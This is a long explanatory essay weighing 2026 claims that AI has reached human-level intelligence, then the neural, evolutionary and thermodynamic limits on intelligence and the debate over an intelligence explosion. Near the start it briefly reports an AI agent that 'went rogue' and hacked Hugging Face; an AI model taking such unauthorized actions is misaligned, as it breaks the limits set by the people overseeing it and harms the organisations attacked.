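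But an accountant who answers every question correctly and never notices that an invoice is missing isn't fully competent. A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that nobody specifies the task in a truly open-ended situation, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. Models can do some of this. GPT-6 Astra had to infer the goal of each ARC game, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's technology went rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But taking a step that nobody authorized isn't the same as choosing one's own goals. The oracle comparison works if intelligence means answering questions well, but less well if it also includes the initiative that people show at work.

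### Learning and errors

The paper's weakest reply concerns learning. It accepts that children learn concepts from few examples while language models need vast amounts of data, but argues that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed only one year.

That is true of their chess, but if both players then took up Go, most people would expect the fast learner to do better, and this is a large part of what we mean by calling someone intelligent. The reply depends on equating intelligence with skill rather than the ability to acquire it, which Chollet disputes. The reply also addresses only learning before mastery, whereas current models retain little from their work after training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares using them to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job."

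Chen and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that models invent facts. They point out that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently, so errors alone can't rule out human-level intelligence. In reply, Elisa Freschi argues on Daily Nous that models make completely different kinds of mistakes from people, and another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky.

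Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models stayed confident. The experiment shows that two systems with the same number of right answers can deserve very different amounts of trust, but it doesn't show that models lack intelligence. The SimpleQA results also suggest that newer models are better at declining to answer.

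### Does the same behavior count equally for a machine?

Several critics reject the second premise when the test-taker is a machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, compares the problem to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent years making convincing fakes. He thinks asking how an AI produces its answers is no more biased than inspecting the apple closely would be in that case.

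Passing an exam can be much stronger evidence of ability for a person than for a model. Suppose, as an invented example, that we think a test-taker has a 50% chance of being able to reason about law, and that anyone who can will pass a certain exam 90% of the time. A person who can't might pass 1% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that a person can reason about law to about 99% (odds of 90 to 1). A model that can't, but has trained on thousands of old answers, might pass 60% of the time, so a pass raises the probability for a model to only 60% (odds of 90 to 60).

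Maudlin is therefore right that the same behavior can be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes the related argument that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then judge it by those signs. But both arguments are weaker when the task is unlike anything in the training data. If a model would almost never succeed without the relevant ability, its success is nearly as strong evidence as a person's. Success at an unfamiliar game is thus better evidence than passing a bar exam, and small talk with a stranger is very poor evidence.

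Maudlin also argues that behavior could never be enough to show intelligence, because a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, since there are about 10^143 possible strings of 100 letters and spaces and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because once we accept that one unintelligent system could give the right answers, a smaller one might too. This is logically correct, but the table seems unintelligent because it only looks up a stored answer, whereas a language model does a great deal of computation to produce one.

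Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further and claims that we already know AI only simulates intelligence. He compares it to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the tricks get, because the methods are ordinary. In his view, computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning, so better results could only make the simulation more convincing.

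A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a program that simulates addition really does add. Feser assumes that reasoning is more like the storm, which is what he needs to prove, and knowing that engineers designed a system to imitate people doesn't settle it. He may be right that machines don't grasp meaning, but that is a different question from how well they perform, and no test score could settle it for him.

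### Can any model fail this standard?

Feser has a better objection to the third premise, which is that the paper says intelligence need not look human but not how far a system may depart from the human pattern before it stops counting as intelligent. On Leiter Reports, one commenter complains that the paper lowers the standard when it suits its argument, and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini says that its conclusion has been true for more than two years. His claim would cover GPT-4, which scored 27% in *A Definition of AGI*.

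A chess program or a chatbot like ELIZA would fail the standard for lack of breadth. The problem is that a language model's gaps are excused one at a time, each by comparison with people who have a similar gap and are still intelligent. Hawking could hardly move, people with some kinds of brain damage can't form new memories, and everyone misremembers things. But Hawking learned from experience and chose his own research problems, and a person with amnesia still has a body, wants things and can notice that something is wrong. No familiar person has all of a language model's gaps at once. If clear human cases are supposed to fix what "sufficient" means, they don't tell us whether a system with this combination qualifies.

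The article's definition also shifts, from a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" to one with sufficient breadth and depth. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that the first definition refers to human abilities, yet the article calls it a bias when critics count abilities that involve moving or interacting with physical things. The article's evidence supports the second definition much better than the first.

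### The same facts under different readings

Chen and colleagues' second version is closest to the average claim, because strength in some areas can make up for weakness in others. *A Definition of AGI* makes the every-ability claim, so one serious gap is enough to rule out AGI, and GPT-5's total of 57% included a zero for storing new memories. Both sides largely agree on the facts, accepting that models do expert-level work in several fields, learn differently from people and sometimes invent information. One could accept every score in *A Definition of AGI* and still agree with Chen and colleagues that those scores are enough for human-level intelligence.

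*Turing cycles* (2026) makes much the same point from the philosophical side. It calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another. It also criticizes the *Nature* piece for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people associate with science-fiction robots or superintelligence.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening a term that originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter in support. This account of the term's history is reasonable, but Legg and Hutter's measure is a continuous scale with no line at the human level, so it can't show that models have failed to reach an original standard.

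Even if people agreed to discuss the average claim, they would still dispute how far test results carry over to life outside the tests. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system has met all the requirements for general intelligence, since the benchmarks don't test them all. Majumdar similarly regards a language model's success as competence on the particular mix of tasks that people have given it. The same caution applies to people, who also do best on familiar work, but we have much more experience of how human abilities carry over.

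Quattrociocchi and colleagues try to settle this with economic evidence. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few firms see meaningful returns. This is weak evidence about intelligence because the estimate is a forecast, and returns also depend on cost, regulation and how quickly companies reorganize. Direct trials on paid work are more informative. In these, AI succeeds at many well-defined office tasks but fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

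The every-ability claim leaves open which abilities belong on the list, and motor control is the obvious hard case. To settle the learning claim, the sides would have to agree on whether notes stored outside the model count as learning. Feser's question about meaning would remain whichever reading they chose.

The conclusion also depends on which people AI is compared with. Chen and colleagues compare models with individuals, whereas Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They are right that no individual could have built modern science alone. But the claim that AI matches a civilization is much stronger than the claim in *Nature*, and failing to match a civilization wouldn't show that AI is less intelligent than a person.

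### Later claims in 2026

Company leaders made bolder announcements than the philosophers, usually with less argument. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. His test was whether an AI agent could create an app that briefly became popular and was worth a billion dollars. An agent could pass that test with one success and very little general ability. Huang also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

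OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more cautious at the time, saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. This standard sets a minimum level for nearly every task, so it is close to a claim about every ability used in computer work.

In the summer, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself faster than people can keep up, had arrived. The Week reported that Bostrom told Business Insider AI showed the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but still lacked continual learning. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the comparison itself, saying there is "no single ladder" that both people and machines are climbing. Huang called talk of a singularity "made up", so even someone who believes that AGI exists may not believe that AI is advancing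 beyond human control.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman welcomed the public to "the AGI era". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about how people may remember the period, not a report that Astra had passed a test. He calls the model "Proto-AGI" because it showed major advances in computer use and rapid learning, but did not reliably match humans across real life or outperform them at most paid work. ARC Prize was right not to claim that Astra's 99.9% score amounted to AGI. Fast learning within a new game weakens one of the main objections to Chen and colleagues, but it is only one of the many abilities included in Brockman's earlier description of AGI.

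## Evidence from the brain and from evolution on limits to human intelligence

Comparing an AI with people shows whether it is above or below the human level, but not how high that level is. If human intelligence is already close to the most that is possible, no machine can be far above it. But "possible" can refer to at least three different limits:

- The selection limit is the level beyond which more intelligence no longer helped our ancestors leave descendants.
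- The neuron limit is the most that any brain made of neurons could achieve.
- The physical limit is the most that any physical system could achieve, whatever its material.

Human intelligence may be far below the best that neurons allow, which may itself be far below the physical limit. Single neurons could be close to the best possible while whole brains fall well short of what neurons allow. Similarly, a delivery van's engine may be nearly as efficient as a gasoline engine can be, but the van is much slower than a gasoline-powered racing car because nobody needed it to be fast. The physical limit depends on matters such as how much energy computation requires, and we can learn little about it from brains.

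### Why growing the brain gets harder

*The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article by Douglas Fox, argues that human brains may be near the limit of what a brain made of neurons can do. Making a brain bigger does little by itself to make it more powerful. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Larger bodies have more skin to monitor and more muscle to control, which takes up much of the extra brain.

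Across mammals, brain mass rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass. A muskrat weighs 16 times as much as a mouse, and its brain is about 8 times as heavy (16^¾ = 8). The human brain is 7.5 times as large as this rule predicts, compared with 5.3 times for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen. So people have much more brain than they need to run the body, but adding more creates a wiring problem.

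Neurons send signals along thin fibers called axons. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are farther apart and need longer axons. Signals then take longer to arrive unless the axons are also thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles its membrane and so roughly doubles the energy it uses, but signals travel only about 40% faster because their speed rises with the square root of the width.

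If a brain doubles in length, width and height, its volume grows eightfold. An axon across it must be twice as long, and its signals must travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time. Signal speed grows with the square root of an axon's width, so the axon must be four times as wide. It then has 16 times the cross-section and, at double the length, 32 times the volume. The same number of axons would take up four times their former share of the brain.

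But the square-root rule applies only to bare axons. Many of the brain's long-distance axons have a fatty insulation called myelin, which solves much of the delay problem because it makes speed rise roughly in proportion to width. With myelin, the axon in the example would need to be only twice as wide, and its volume would grow eightfold, in step with the brain.

If each neuron is to stay connected to the same share of the others, a brain with 100 times as many neurons needs 10,000 times as many connections. Real brains don't add connections that quickly. They group neurons with similar functions into tightly connected modules, with far fewer connections between modules. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this division into specialized areas, which biologists long considered a sign of intelligence, is mainly a way to cope with size. Even so, the axons that connect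 neurons take up a larger share of bigger brains, which leaves a smaller share for the parts of the cells that do the computing.

A larger brain would also need more energy. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and most of the cortex's energy goes to communication between neurons. An adult who burns 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest uses about 340 of them on the brain, so doubling the amount of brain tissue would require about 340 more. In newborns, the brain uses 60 to 65% of the body's resting energy.

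### Why neurons can't shrink much further

Noise makes it hard to avoid the slowness and energy use of a large brain by packing more, smaller neurons into the same space. Axons carry signals as pulses of voltage, which arise when ion channels, tiny valves in the membrane, open and let charged atoms through. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. A stiffer channel would be more reliable but would take more energy to open, so neurons rely on having many unreliable ones.

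With 10,000 channels, each open at random half the time, the number open at any moment typically differs from its average by about 1%. With 100 channels, it typically differs by about 10%. A thin axon has room for fewer channels, and each one that opens changes the voltage more. In a very thin axon, a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse even when the neuron hasn't sent one.

In 2005, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin used computer simulations to find how thin an axon can be. According to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, axons thinner than 150 to 300 nanometers, depending on the type, produced a noticeable rate of false pulses, more than one every 50 seconds. In Scientific American, Laughlin calls axons of 150 to 200 nanometers "impossibly noisy", but that is a stronger claim than the published results support.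 In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) report about one false pulse a second at 200 nanometers and find that communication breaks down at 80 to 100 nanometers.

The axons that connect nearby neurons in the cortex are about 300 nanometers wide on average. At half that width, they would take up a quarter of the space, but their signals would travel about 30% more slowly and some would be false. The thinnest axons in the brain are therefore close to the minimum workable width, though the average axon could still shrink with these drawbacks.

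Noise already degrades signals at existing axon widths. In a simulated squid-type axon 200 nanometers wide, each pulse carried about 3.5 bits at the start but 2.6 bits two millimeters along, mainly because its timing had become less exact. Fewer than 1% of pulses failed to arrive. These figures come from simulations because it is very hard to record from such thin fibers. But when Faisal and Laughlin changed the main properties of their simulated axons by up to 50%, they found the same kinds of errors in every axon that still worked.

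A neuron's main body can't shrink indefinitely either. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that simulated compartments less than 5 micrometers across fire by accident more than ten times a second. They also seem too small to hold the mitochondria needed to power their signals.

### How primates got around one apparent limit

Primates partly avoid this limit. In 2007, the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues reported that most neurons in the primate cortex are hardly larger in species with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain weighs about twice as much as a marmoset's and has about twice as many neurons. Among rodents, a species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60% more neurons.

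According to Scientific American, the human brain has 100 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Later counts put the human total nearer 86 billion. A rodent brain with that many neurons would still weigh about 36 kilograms by the same scaling rule, so the correction has little effect on the comparison.

Someone who had studied only rodents could easily have mistaken their trend for a limit on all brains, and would have been wrong by a factor of about 25. The trend across primates might mislead us in the same way. However, primates avoided the rodent trend by keeping their neurons small, and noise in thin axons prevents brains from repeating that change many times.

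### Diminishing returns

Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns on brainpower: "it becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it." Popular accounts have sometimes gone further. Reville, in *Have we reached the limit of our intelligence?*, a newspaper column based on the same article, tells readers to expect "little if any further improvement".

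Laughlin's version is better supported. The case so far rests entirely on growing drawbacks: longer wires, higher energy use and more noise. None of this establishes a level of intelligence at which improvement stops, and nobody knows how to convert axon widths into scores on a reasoning test. Whether an improvement is worthwhile also depends on how hard food is to get, and food has become much easier to get since human brains evolved.

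The simplest evidence that the typical brain isn't at the neuron limit is that people differ in intelligence. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ score above 160, and their brains are made of the same kinds of cells as everyone else's. The neuron limit must be at least as high as the intelligence of the smartest people, though this doesn't tell us how much higher it is.

It is less clear what makes those brains better. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) cites a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people. Larger, later analyses have found correlations closer to 0.2 to 0.25, so size accounts for only about 5% of the differences in ability. Scientific American also describes two 2009 studies in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory, though one study had only 29 participants. In 2018,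 Kruschwitz and colleagues found no link between intelligence and the overall efficiency of brain networks in more than 1,000 people, so this part of the case now looks weak.

### Why aren't people smarter already?

Perhaps human intelligence stopped well short of the neuron limit because more of it gave no net reproductive advantage. Bostrom and Sandberg approach this by asking, of any proposed improvement to the human body or mind, why we haven't already evolved it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good answer, they think we should suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

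One is that the trade-offs have changed. A hunter-gatherer in a bad season might not have been able to find another 340 kilocalories a day, but in a rich country a sandwich provides that much. A larger head also used to put both mother and child at risk during birth, because it has to fit through a pelvis that also has to work for walking upright. Cesarean sections have made that risk much smaller. Some anthropologists now think that a mother's energy supply limits growth before birth more than her pelvis does, but that limit would also depend on food. Babies could instead have grown more after birth, but a longer period of helplessness was far more dangerous then than it is now.

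The demands on the brain have also changed. Nobody needed to read until a few thousand years ago, and hunter-gatherers seem to have managed without counting much beyond five or ten. It would be surprising if brains that evolved under those conditions were the best possible for algebra.

Another answer is that natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't the same as what people value. A talent for mathematics may make someone's life better without giving them more children. Bostrom and Sandberg note that higher IQ is associated with lower fertility in many modern societies. Selection could therefore stop favoring greater mathematical ability at a very low level, even if a much better mathematical brain would have required no extra resources to build.

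Human intelligence may also be limited because some improvements were out of evolution's reach. Cells can't make silicon chips. Evolution also works in small steps, and it can get stuck when a step along the way would be too harmful. For example, people might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a large one. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares the evolution of the brain to building a battleship out of modified airplane parts.

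Even a useful mutation may not have had enough time to spread. In the simplest model, a mutation that starts in 0.01% of a population and raises fitness by a fraction s needs about 9.2/s generations to reach 50%. With an advantage of 10%, that takes 92 generations, or about 2,300 years. With an advantage of 0.1%, it takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, which is most of the time our species has existed.

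There is also some evidence that evolution found a very good design. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look completely different, but according to the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth, their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic layout. When separate lineages arrive at the same layout, there may be little left to improve in it. But if Roth is right, bees and people share this layout and still differ enormously in intelligence, so a mature layout can leave a lot of room for intelligence to improve.

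### Trade-offs within the mind

The need for food and the demands of childbirth limit intelligence from outside the mind. Psychologists who study drugs for improving memory or attention have argued that mental abilities also trade off against each other, so more of one isn't always better.

Persistence is a good example. Suppose a forager picks berries from bushes five minutes' walk apart. The forager picks the easy berries first, and after t minutes has picked a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the berries on a bush.

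| Minutes at each bush | Share of the bush picked | Share picked per minute, including the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 6.7% |

A forager who always gives up after one minute would benefit from more persistence, but one who stays for three minutes would do worse with more. Attention also helps only up to a point, since someone who never drops a hopeless approach to a problem won't find a better one. The effects of stimulant drugs sometimes fit this pattern. In several experiments, the drugs helped people with low scores but did little for people with high scores, or even lowered their scores.

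Other trade-offs are between different abilities. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at recognizing faces, because he remembered each changing expression and had trouble seeing what stayed the same.

These are good reasons to doubt that one simple change, such as a better memory, would make people smarter overall, but they are weaker evidence that overall intelligence has reached its maximum. If abilities mostly competed with each other, people who did well on one mental test would tend to do badly on others, but Spearman found the opposite. This doesn't rule out trade-offs. People who spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, because some have higher incomes, even though every household has to choose between the two. A healthier brain could likewise be better at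 everything and still face trade-offs. But that would mean that brains differ in some general resource, and that most people have less of it than they could.

### Many small genetic differences

Genetics provides a more direct way to check whether human intelligence has room to increase. Differences in intelligence between people come partly from their genes, and this genetic influence is spread across thousands of places in the genome where one version is associated with very slightly higher test scores. Everyone has a mixture of helpful and unhelpful versions.

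In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hsu used this to argue that human intelligence could be far higher than any yet seen. As a simplified case, suppose there are 10,000 such places, all with effects of the same size, each with two equally common versions, and ignore the environment. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The luckiest of 8 billion people would have about 5,300. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000/50 = 100 standard deviations above the average. Hsu put the result at more than 1,000 IQ points.

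The arithmetic is correct. When a trait depends on many small differences, even a huge population contains only a small part of the possible range. But the conclusion holds only if the effects keep adding up at the same rate far beyond the range of people alive today, where there are no data.

The same calculation gives an impossible result for height, which also depends on thousands of small genetic differences. The standard deviation of height among men is about 7 centimeters, so a man with every height-increasing variant would be 100 standard deviations, or 7 meters, taller than average. He would be nearly 9 meters tall, and his bones and heart would fail long before he reached that height. The brain has its own constraints in energy, wiring and heat, and there is no reason to expect that intelligence could rise by 100 standard deviations before those constraints limited it.

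Hsu's best reply is that breeders have taken crops and farm animals many standard deviations beyond their ancestors. This is true, and it shows that a trait can be pushed beyond its existing range. But modern meat chickens, which grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, often have leg and heart problems. Breeders changed a trait farmers wanted changed and accepted side effects that would have been fatal in the wild.

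The starting figures also have problems. A genetic marker that goes with higher scores may only be near the version that matters. Some versions affect a child's scores through the parents' behavior rather than the child's own brain, so changing them in the child would not raise the child's score. Others may raise test scores but harm something else. As Hsu acknowledged, an IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because IQ is a rank among people and there is nobody at that level to rank.

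So his figure isn't a credible estimate. It does seem reasonable to make the much weaker claim that combinations of existing human genes could produce people somewhat more intelligent than anyone who has lived. Even that would show that evolution hasn't taken human intelligence all the way to the neuron limit.

### Selection in the last 10,000 years

If gene variants that help intelligence were becoming more common until recently, human intelligence was probably still evolving. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. It tested whether each genetic variant had steadily become more or less common, after allowing for migration and mixing between populations. It found 479 places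 in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, many of which affect immunity, skin color or metabolism.

The researchers also used polygenic scores, which add up all the variants associated with a trait in living people, weighted by the size of their effects. Over 10,000 years, the score for intelligence rose by 0.74 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12. The score for household income rose by 1.12 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. It was spread so thinly across the genome that the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 locations, depending on the trait, before it disappeared.

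Migration that the analysis didn't correct for could produce a false result of this kind, so Akbari and colleagues repeated the test for schooling with effects measured in East Asians, whose population history is separate. The result held up, and it also did, less strongly, with effects measured within families. The statistical evidence that these variants became more common is therefore good.

The effect of this rise on intelligence is much less certain. The 0.74 is in standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. If a score accounts for 5% of the differences in test results, about as much as published scores for intelligence have, a rise of 0.74 corresponds to 0.74 × √0.05 × 15, or about 2.5 IQ points. The true figure could be larger if variants that the score misses also became more common. It could also be zero, because the variants' effects were estimated in people from industrial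 societies with schools and written tests, and the same variants may have had different effects in a Bronze Age village.

The researchers give several reasons for caution. Selection could not have acted on years of schooling before schools existed. The variants for higher test scores overlap heavily with those that protect against type 2 diabetes, so diet may have driven the selection. A separate analysis could not determine whether the schooling result came from cognitive ability or from other traits that keep people in school. The score for brain volume showed no change. The trend also isn't permanent, since variants for more schooling became less common in Iceland during the past century. The study follows one region through time and doesn't compare living populations with each other.

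The result is suggestive evidence about limits. If it does reflect mental ability, people 10,000 years ago were below both the neuron limit and the selection limit for farming societies. It is weak evidence about how much room is left, because selection can stop when a trait no longer affects how many children people have, even if the trait could go much further.

Those 10,000 years are also a small and late part of human evolution. The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* reports that David Reich, the study's senior researcher, considers the period from 1 to 2 million years ago the most important, and that ancient DNA can't be used to study it. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal during that period. DNA from then might have shown whether growth slowed because larger brains needed more food and made birth harder, or because they had stopped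 being useful.

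## Whether limits on brains are limits on machines

Noise in thin axons and the resources needed for long wiring limit brains because brains are made of neurons. Chips have no axons, and the birth canal doesn't limit their size. Brains being near their limit is therefore a reason to think machines can't go far beyond people only if the same constraint applies to both. The main candidates are the energy computation needs, the culture every mind learns from, and the amount anyone could learn from the available data.

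### How close the brain is to the energy limit

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a long essay on an online forum, argues in detail that the brain is already near the practical limit of energy efficiency. If so, matching it will use up most of the possible improvement in hardware. If the brain instead used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines matched people.

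The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest amount of heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, Landauer's minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain operation is roughly one signal passing through one synapse, the junction between two neurons. If a brain runs on 20 watts and does 10^15 operations a second, each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, nearly seven million times the minimum.

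This doesn't mean an engineer could build a brain seven million times as efficient. A synapse scales an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, which is something like a multiplication, and a digital computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases 16 bits. Reliability also takes energy. By Cannell's figures, a bit held with little more than the minimum energy is wrong almost half the time, and a very reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), some 50 times the minimum.

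Synapses are also analog. They represent the strength of a signal by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane, and a count of N particles varies at random by about √N. An accuracy of one part in 256, which is what 8 bits provide, therefore takes about 65,000 (256²) particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. He also estimates that reliable signaling along all the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt. The table shows how these additions shrink the gap.

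| What the minimum includes | Minimum power for 10^15 operations a second | How many times more a 20-watt brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit per operation | 3 microwatts | 7 million |
| Erasing 16 bits per operation | 50 microwatts | 420,000 |
| The same 16 bits at 1 electronvolt each | 2.6 milliwatts | 7,800 |
| An analog multiplication (about 6,000 electronvolts) | 1 watt | 20 |
| The multiplication plus wiring | 2 watts | 10 |

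Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. This depends on an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. If it performs only 10^14, the factor would be nearer 20.

Most of the reduction in the table comes from assumptions about how the machine works. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects to each of them. A computer could in principle recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable and lose only Landauer's minimum when it erases the bit. Nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

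Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which, like brains, lose the energy of each signal as heat. He considers machines that recover that energy impractical for the foreseeable future, but he agreed that he should have stated the restriction more consistently. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the brain is near a limit set by the laws of physics. Cannell may still be right about the kinds of computer people know how to build, but that is an engineering forecast, which a new invention could prove wrong.

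### Why energy efficiency isn't intelligence

Even if no conventional computer can be more efficient than the brain, a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts or so. Cannell calculates that a brain-sized network on a 2021 graphics chip would need about 300 kilowatts if the chip had to fetch every connection from memory 100 times a second. That is 15,000 times the brain's power. But a 100-megawatt data center could run more than 300 such networks, and copies that use the same connections can share each fetch, which lowers the power needed per copy.

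Cannell makes a similar calculation for speed. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and chips run about a million times faster. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at the speed of neurons would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. He infers that brains are slow because slowness saves energy. This is a good explanation for brains, but machines don't have to be slow for the same reason, because they can draw far more power than a body gets from food.

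Signals also take time to travel within a machine spread across a building. At half the speed of light, a signal takes about 0.7 microseconds to cross 100 meters. The fastest signals in the brain take about a millisecond to cross 10 centimeters, so the machine would still have a large advantage in signal delay.

Energy use is a poor guide to the quality of thought, even within one brain. Sharna Jamadar, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and her colleagues reviewed research on the energy used in thinking. They found that effortful, goal-directed tasks use only 5% more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). A brain that uses 20 watts at rest would use about 21 on a difficult proof. The quality of thought depends on how the brain uses its energy, and in a computer, software determines how energy is used. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency*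 makes this point against Cannell, arguing that the first priority is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's.

Cannell calls his case that the brain's software is also efficient "softer and less quantitative". He doesn't claim that machines can't far surpass people, and said so when another participant in the discussion attributed that view to him. He mainly argues against the idea that an AI could rewrite its own code and become vastly more capable within days on the same hardware. Energy limits make it harder to get large improvements without building more chips, but they don't set a maximum for a machine that has years and many data centers.

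### Surroundings and culture as the bottleneck

François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argues against the same idea of an AI that repeatedly designs a better one, with an argument that doesn't depend on hardware. In his view, a mind can solve problems only as part of a larger system that includes its body, its surroundings and its culture. He suggests that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Someone with a gifted brain 10,000 years ago had no writing and few problems to practice on. People with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally exceptional achievements. He concludes that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, so improving a brain alone would do little to increase what it can achieve.

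Chollet is right that culture is necessary, since no infant invents calculus, however good its brain. But that doesn't show that better brains add little. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has many of the same opportunities as a child and still never learns algebra. A language model also gets a great deal of human culture from its training text.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, makes several of these objections in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI points out that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. Differences within a species are therefore a poor guide to what a differently built mind could do. The smartest people have brains of much the same size and design as everyone else's, and nobody has observed a brain a hundred times larger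 or a thousand times faster.

On the octopus body, MIRI distinguishes between needing some experience and needing a lot. Its example is a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A program with that number built in predicts as well as possible from the first flip but can't adapt to another coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts without an opinion and gives heads this probability:

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

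Before any flips, the rule gives a 50% chance of heads. After 146 heads in 200 flips, it gives 147/202, or 72.8%, and it would have worked just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A general learner thus loses a little accuracy at the start and then does almost as well as the specialist. An AI might similarly need a few days to learn to control an unfamiliar body, which would hardly limit its intelligence.

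The strongest example in the reply is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind. People learn Go from teachers and a large record of past games. The original AlphaGo also started with human games, but AlphaGo Zero played only against itself and was better than any person within three days. In Go, a machine could replace centuries of culture with experience it generated itself. This worked because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. It can't simulate an unknown disease that way, so Chollet's point about surroundings still applies to much of science.

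Chollet also argued that science advances at a steady pace even though tools keep improving and the number of researchers keeps growing. MIRI replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, but largely accepted his description of recent science and blamed human bureaucracies. If he is right about the pace, the cause could instead be that discoveries get harder to make. Genewein and colleagues describe the future of AI research as a race between AI's growing contribution and the growing effort that each advance requires, and say that neither is easy to measure early on.

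### Whether people already learn nearly as well as possible

In March 2026, Chollet proposed a more direct limit. In posts quoted in an essay by the economist Noah Smith, which Asia Times republished, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks even smart people aren't quite at the bound. He also expects machines to be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

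In theory, there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn. A learner can't extract more information from data than the data contain, and AIXI marks the upper bound on average. But because AIXI is uncomputable, nobody knows how close humans come to that bound. Human learning could be nearly optimal for the kind of pattern an ARC puzzle uses and well short of optimal for statistics.

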